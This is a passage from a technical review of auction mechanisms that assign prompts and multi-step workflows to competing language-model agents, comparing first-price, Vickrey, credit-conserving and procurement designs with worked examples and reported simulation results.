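The simulation treats the agents' estimates as correct, but errors in them could easily reduce welfare more than shading does. At the typical equilibrium, shading lowered welfare per prompt by only 0.006, from a possible 0.768 to 0.762. Errors of just 0.003 in the estimates could lower it as much, by the 2e bound from the section on agents that don't know their own value. The models that Fradkin and Krishnan tested were poor at estimating both their chances of success and their token costs.

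The estimates also contain sampling noise. A success rate of 70% measured on 16 prompts has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The highest of 110 such estimates tends to be too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The optimum of 0.768 and the auction's lead over the fixed rules are therefore probably inflated.

Trivedi and colleagues assume that the platform or user reports rewards honestly. They also assume that agents have reached an equilibrium, although models that are still learning to bid could do better or worse. Their search starts from honest bids, so it may miss equilibria that it can't reach by gradually lowering the bids.

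The simulation uses older open-weight models, many of them small, such as Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. Current frontier models come from fewer developers, and on the hardest tasks the best model may have no close rival. Their costs also depend on how long they work on a prompt, but the simulation gives each model a fixed cost. The 99.2% figure is good evidence that shading does little harm when many similar models compete, but not that this holds for frontier models.

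### Filtering and reserve prices

A platform can influence how competitive its market is, for example by admitting only promising models to each auction. The winner is then at least as good as the weakest model admitted, but the filter may exclude the best model.

Trivedi and colleagues tested a filter that lets a model bid only if its average value in the prompt's cluster is at least a fraction β of the leading model's average. In markets of five random models, a β of up to 0.6 left average welfare at about 99% of the optimum. The bottom 0.1% of adversarial results improved from 94.7% to 96.0%. Above 0.7, the filter began to exclude models that were best on some prompts. When β was 1, only the cluster's leader could bid, and average welfare fell to about 91%.

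The platform can also enter a model of its own, publish that model's value for each prompt, and bid exactly that amount. No other agent can then win with a lower bid, so the platform's model sets a reserve price. The competitive-floor proof gives a guarantee of:

(1 − 1/e) + (1/e) × (average value of the platform's model / M)

This condition needs to hold only on average, unlike a competitive floor with no failures. If the platform's model is worth half of M on average, the guarantee is 82%, even if it is useless for some prompts. In the simulation, the benefit was small because the markets were already about 98% efficient. With five random rivals alongside the strongest model, the bottom 0.1% of adversarial results rose from 94% to 96% of the optimum as the platform's model moved into the top half of the ranking.

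The guarantee depends on the platform publishing its model's true value. Suppose that value is 0.60 but the platform announces 0.75 so that it can charge outside models at least 0.75. If the best outside model's value for a prompt is 0.70, the platform's model serves the prompt, and welfare is 0.60 instead of 0.70.

### First-price or truthful rules

The main proposals for these markets are similar, differing mainly in whether the winner pays according to its own bid or the runner-up's. In Trivedi and colleagues' design, the winner earns a reward for its answer and pays its own bid. In the truthful auctions of Chen and colleagues and Artola Velasco and colleagues, the winner receives the measured value of its answer minus the runner-up's offer.

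The strongest argument for first-price auctions is that the winner can check the price. If A bids 0.90 and B bids 0.80 in a second-price auction, a dishonest platform could invent a bid of 0.89 and charge A an extra 0.09. A can't detect this because the bids are sealed. But if the platform also evaluates the answers, it could still cheat A under a first-price rule by withholding the reward.

Trivedi and colleagues, citing a 1985 paper by Robinson, note that collusion is also easier in second-price auctions. Suppose B agrees to bid zero, so that A wins with a bid of 0.90 and pays nothing. B can't profit by breaking the agreement, because it would have to pay 0.90 for a prompt worth 0.80 to it. In a first-price auction, A benefits from the agreement only if it bids low. If A bids 0.10, B can break the agreement by bidding 0.11 and earn 0.69.

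Truthful rules are simpler for bidders, who don't need to predict their rivals' bids. These predictions soon go out of date in a market where new models keep arriving. Truthful rules also help most where first-price auctions lose the most welfare. With honest bids and correct estimates, a second-price auction would have avoided the 5.1% loss in the group with one generalist. In the full EmbedLLM market, it could have raised welfare by only about 1%, which may not justify requiring a trusted auctioneer.

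VCG payments can sometimes be computed quickly, although slow computation is another common objection to truthful rules. *Inference Auctions* (2026) uses VCG payments to decide whose requests a busy language model server should process first. The server handles requests with the same opening text together to reuse its earlier computation. This restriction also makes the best schedule easy to find, because the server only has to order the groups by their average bid. VCG payments then add almost nothing to the computing time. Nisan and Ronen described this approach of limiting the allocations in advance. The design doesn't prevent users from colluding, a problem the paper leaves for future work.

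## Chains and workflows of agents

The markets described so far sell each prompt once, to a model that does the whole job. Many tasks instead pass through several agents. One model might search for sources, a second write a draft and a third check it. A good search is valuable only because it improves the final answer, and the searcher has to be paid before anyone knows how good that answer is.

Holland (1985) describes a market-based solution to this problem, the "bucket brigade" algorithm, for programs made of many simple if-then rules. The rules that fit the current situation compete to act, and each bids a small fraction of the strength it has built up, with more specific rules bidding more. The winner pays its bid to the rules that acted just before it. Only the last rules in a chain earn a reward from outside, but over many repetitions the payments pass it back to the earlier ones.

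Eric Baum pointed out in 1996 that an agent's ideal bid is the total future reward to expect if it acts now and the best agents act afterwards. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe is the first proof that agents pursuing their own profit can reach an equilibrium with such bids. They replaced the bucket brigade's first-price rule with a second-price one:

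1. Agents bid for the task in its current state, for instance a set of notes.
2. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.
3. The winner does its part of the work, bears the cost and collects any reward.
4. It sells the result in the next auction and receives the highest bid.

Leaving out a discount for later payments, the winner's profit is:

profit = reward − cost + highest bid at the next step − second-highest bid at this step

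### A three-step example

Suppose a customer pays 1 for an answer that passes a test. The job consists of searching, writing and checking. A thorough search costs 0.20 and a quick one 0.05. Two writers do equally good work at costs of 0.10 and 0.15. A careful check costs 0.10 and a fast one 0.02. With a careful check, the answer passes 90% of the time after a thorough search and 50% after a quick one. With a fast check, the figures are 72% and 32%.

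The bids follow from working backwards. Each agent bids what it expects to receive minus its own cost:

| Step | Agent | Bid after a thorough search | Bid after a quick search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Careful checker | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| 3 | Fast checker | 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 | 0.32 − 0.02 = 0.30 |
| 2 | Cheaper writer | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| 2 | Dearer writer | 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 |

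At step 1, the thorough searcher can sell its notes for 0.70, so it bids 0.50. The quick searcher can sell its notes for 0.30, so it bids 0.25. The thorough searcher wins, and the cheaper writer and the careful checker win the later steps. This is the best plan, with welfare of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The searchers need information about what writers pay for each kind of notes, but not about how checking works.

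At the last step, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, as in any second-price auction. At earlier steps, an agent's value depends on later bids, so Chang and colleagues prove only that honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium. If the number of steps is limited, this equilibrium is the only one left after repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies, starting from the last step.

### Short-sighted agents and exact copies

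The proof treats agents as short-sighted, caring only about their profit from the current transaction. If a single agent could both write and check, it could bid 100 for its own draft, pay the second-highest bid of 0.70, and receive 100 as the seller. The platform would have to supply the other 99.30.

Payments don't balance even when agents are short-sighted. In the example, the careful checker pays 0.70 for the draft, but the writer receives 0.80. The careful checker could bid 5 and still pay 0.70. Writers would then bid far too much for notes, and searchers far too much for the job. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

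One solution is to give every agent an exact copy. Two copies have the same value, so at the honest equilibrium the two highest bids are equal, and the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. Copies also create competition while agents are still learning to bid, which makes the bad equilibria of second-price auctions less likely.

Chang and colleagues tested three payment rules:

| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives |
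|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid |
| Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Highest bid |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid |

In one simulation, agents had to move five steps to the right to earn a reward of 0.8. Without copies, they failed to learn the direct route under any rule. Bids fell almost to zero under the bucket brigade and the credit-conserving rule, while the Vickrey rule produced a bubble in which the agent for moving left outbid the agent for moving right. With copies, the credit-conserving rule led to the most accurate bids and the fastest learning.

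### A single buyer can starve the chain

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that exact copies are unrealistic in a market with independent owners. If the thorough searcher has a copy, it pays 0.50 for the job, spends 0.20 and sells its notes for 0.70, so it earns nothing. No owner would therefore want to copy its own model, and each would try to stop rivals from copying it.

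The opposite extreme, in which the careful checker is the only checker, is worse. Under the Vickrey rule, it bids 0.80 and pays nothing, so the platform has to pay the writer the full 0.80. Under the credit-conserving rule, the writer receives nothing. Under the first-price rule, the checker learns to bid almost nothing, perhaps 0.01, for a draft that cost at least 0.10 to write. Writers lose money under the last two rules and leave. Nobody then buys notes, so the searchers leave too, and welfare is zero when it could have been 0.50.

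Gemp and colleagues observed this collapse in a simulated translation market. Each agent translated between one pair of languages, and a finished translation paid $1. Translating French to English cost $0.02 through Spanish and $0.50 directly. With one agent for each pair, the Vickrey rule needed large subsidies, such as $0.88 at the Spanish step, and the market failed under the other two rules. Adding competitors with somewhat different costs restored the cheap route.

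The collapse also depends on agents being short-sighted. A checker that planned ahead would pay the writer enough to stay in business, because it can't earn anything without drafts to check. The assumption of short-sightedness, which makes honest bidding an equilibrium, therefore also makes a single buyer more destructive.

Weak competition can lower welfare even when the market does not collapse. Suppose the rule is first-price, and weak rivals let the winning writer and checker bid 40% below their values. After a thorough search, the checker bids 0.48. The draft is then worth 0.38 to the writer after its cost, so the writer bids 0.228, and the thorough searcher's value falls to 0.028. The same calculation gives the quick searcher a value of 0.034. If both searchers shade by the same proportion, the quick one wins, and welfare falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Shading at each step reduces the value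 passed back to earlier steps, which hurts expensive early work the most.

### Learning how much to shade

Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule for their main experiments because it needs no subsidies and passes on the whole winning bid. Trivedi and colleagues had found that bid shading does little harm in auctions for single prompts when competition is strong.

In these experiments, a language model does each agent's work and a small neural network sets the agent's bids. The network learns what a state is worth to the agent, which is the expected highest bid at the next step minus the agent's cost. It multiplies this value by a shading factor between 0 and 1 to get the bid.

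The most successful method, mirror descent, lowers the factor after a win and raises it after a loss, with larger changes when the value is more uncertain. For example, an agent with a value of 0.50 and a factor of 0.90 bids their product, 0.45. With a step size of 0.1, the factor's new target is 0.90 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.81 after a win and 0.90 × e^(0.1) ≈ 0.99 after a loss.

Two other methods struggled when each language pair had only two agents, but worked with four. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of the price it has to beat, so it bids too little half the time even when its estimates are centred on the right price. A method that always chose the bid with the highest expected profit tended to bid low and lose. The losses confirmed its estimate that the price was above its bid, so it stopped learning before finding out how far above.

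PPO, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, compared each result with the agent's average past profit. As competition increased and margins shrank, even a profitable win could fall below that average and count as a failure, so the agent learned to bid too little.

### Results with language models

The largest gain came in the News Market, a set of questions about 1,000 invented corporate and scientific controversies. The evidence for each is spread across four collections of documents, such as news reports and social media posts. Two agents compete to search each collection, one with narrow queries and one with broad ones, and a sales agent writes the final answer. Gemp and colleagues compared this market with single models that controlled the whole search:

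| System | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, single controller | 48.4% | 0.035¢ |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, market | 73.4% | 0.102¢ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single controller | 78.8% | 1.060¢ |

These market figures are for agents that learned to bid with mirror descent. When they learned with PPO, the market succeeded on 40.0% of tasks, less than the single controller with the same model. The learning method therefore mattered as much as having a market.

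On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, agents bid to write, check and correct solutions. A "submitter" agent bids to hand in the current answer, so the system makes another correction only if some agent outbids the submitter. The auction solved 74.83% of problems, compared with 72.59% for a router that used a prompted model to decide when to stop. Both averaged about one correction for every four problems. Always making two corrections solved 71.80%.

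On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two of ten paragraphs, the market was no better than a single controller using the same model (85.0% against 84.8%) and cost about eight times as much.

All three systems are less decentralized than they look, because a central language model called an assessor scores the current options. In the News Market and HotpotQA, it gives every agent a score from 0 to 10, and each agent's network mainly maps that score to a value. The assessor's instructions in the News Market also contain much of the plan, including to score the sales agent 0 or 1 until the evidence is complete and to give high scores to agents that can supply missing facts.

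A good test of the bidding would be to give each step to the agent with the highest score and measure how much performance falls. The comparison with a single controller can't separate the auction's effect from the assessor's. On Omni-MATH, the router is a closer comparison, but the auction used value estimates trained on similar problems, while the router relied on a prompt. The assessor also accounts for about half of the News Market's running cost and almost all of HotpotQA's.

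### Assigning the whole workflow at once

A platform that knows a job's steps in advance can run one auction for all of them. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a mechanism, called STAR. Each provider reports its cost per unit of computing work, and the platform assigns all the tasks together.

Assigning tasks one by one can be wasteful because a model has to read all the earlier work when it takes over from another. Suppose a coding job requires planning, editing and verification. Only a strong model, which costs 5 cents per unit of work, can plan and verify, but a cheap model, which costs 1 cent per unit, can do the edit. Writing the edit takes 1 unit. Reading the context takes 2 units for a model that is taking over, and 0.2 for a model that has it stored. Leaving out work that is the same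 in both plans, the costs are:

| Who edits | Cheap model | Strong model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | (1 + 2) × 1 = 3 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 13 cents |
| Strong model | 0 | (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) × 5 = 7 | 7 cents |

STAR turns each provider's reported cost into a score that never falls as the reported cost rises, and chooses the assignment with the lowest total of score × workload. A provider therefore never gets more work by reporting a higher cost, as Myerson's lemma requires. For each unit of work, the platform pays the highest cost the provider could have reported and still received that unit.

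Liu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then a dominant strategy and that an honest provider never loses money. A sole supplier doesn't leave the other agents short here, but it is expensive for the platform. In the coding example, the strong model would get the same work whatever cost it reported. So if its cost could be as high as 8 cents per unit, the platform would pay it 8 cents per unit, even though its actual cost is 5.

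If the scores equal the reported costs, the assignment minimizes total computing cost, so it is efficient. STAR uses different scores to reduce what the user pays. For a cost c that is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and d, the score is 2c − a. A provider with a cost of 5 and a range starting at 1 scores 9, while one with a cost of 6 and a range starting at 5 scores 7. STAR chooses the second because its score is lower, although it costs more to run. Liu and colleagues prove that this minimizes the expected total payment among deterministic mechanisms with the same two guarantees, if costs are independent and the scores rise with cost.

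In one simulation with very different cost distributions, STAR reduced payments by 27% but raised computing costs by 15%, compared with the efficient version. When every provider's cost was spread evenly over its range, payments fell by only 1% to 3%, and in most tests the difference could have been due to chance. Mistakes in the assumed distributions don't affect truthfulness, but they may make the user pay more than necessary.

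Considering the whole workflow had a larger effect. It cut computing costs by 67% in a simulated job where one task fed 100 others and each transfer of context was 16 times as long as the receiving task's output. The saving was 2% when the two were equally long, and zero when models couldn't reuse stored context.

STAR needs very little information from providers, but the platform must know almost everything else: the workflow, the length of every input and output, which models can do each task, and the probability distribution of each provider's costs. The earlier evidence that models predict their own token use badly suggests that accurate workloads will be hard to obtain. STAR also assumes that every eligible model does its task well enough, so it doesn't reward better work.

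### Contractors that hire subcontractors

A third design lets agents divide the job themselves. *Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nested procurement auctions, in which agents compete to do a task at a low price and the winner can subcontract parts of it. According to Gemp and colleagues, one central model estimates what the work is worth, and the agents estimate only their own costs. The market therefore doesn't rely on each agent's estimate of resale value, but an error in the central estimate affects the whole market.

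A chain of auctions can be inefficient even if each auction is truthful. Suppose a contractor's own part of a job costs 0.30, and it can hire one of two subcontractors, whose costs are 0.20 and 0.28. In a second-price auction, it hires the first and pays 0.28, so it truthfully bids 0.58 for the whole job. It loses to a rival that can do everything itself for 0.55, although the contractor and subcontractor could have done the job for 0.50. The contractor's bid includes the subcontractor's profit of 0.08 as a cost, and these margins add up with more levels of subcontracting.

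### Removing agents that lose money

The other designs depend on agents that bid well. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) returns to the bucket brigade and relies on bankruptcy instead. Each agent is a language model with a fixed bid, a balance of money and two prompts, one for deciding when to act and one with instructions for what to do. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents ready to act pays its bid to the previous winner. The last agent to act receives the reward for the task.

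All agents pay a periodic rent, and the system removes those that run out of money. It creates new agents by varying the prompts of rich agents or correcting the prompts of failed ones. The first time a new agent is ready to act, its bid is slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one trial. Its bid never changes after that. The agents have no strategy for making a profit, so the question of truthful bidding doesn't arise.

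Qi and colleagues prove that, in a situation that keeps recurring, the highest surviving bid approaches the value of the best available agent. An agent that bids more than it earns on average eventually goes bankrupt, while one that bids less has a chance of surviving. The result assumes that average earnings in that situation stay constant and that good new agents keep appearing while bids are too low. The first assumption is doubtful because an agent's earnings depend on the next agent's bid, and the population keeps changing.

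A second theorem bounds the market's loss compared with a central planner that always picks the best agent. If every bid is within β of the agent's true value, the market loses at most 2β per step, which is the same as the 2e bound for inaccurate reports. With β = 0.05, the market in the three-step example could lose up to 0.30 of the possible 0.50.

Fixed bids make this condition hard to meet. The careful checker should bid 0.80 for a draft based on a thorough search and 0.40 for one based on a quick search. If it bid the same for both, writers would have no reason to pay more for better notes. With fixed bids, the system would need separate checkers that each respond to only one kind of draft.

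The headline results are strong, but some come from the best of several runs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a group of Llama 3.1 8B agents restricted to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run and to 43.9% on average. The unrestricted model scored 51.9%. On questions about company filings, the average was 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with access to all the tools.

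Tests on the company filings also suggest that the auction contributed less than the selection of agents. Without the auction, average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 48.0%. It fell to 33.5% when the system stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0% when it stopped creating corrected versions of failed ones.

The platform needs to know only the final reward and which agents are ready to act, but it has to control the whole population and run many training tasks. Bankruptcy doesn't stop collusion. Qi and colleagues note that payments within a colluding group cancel out, so the group can survive as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders, and may even become a monopoly.
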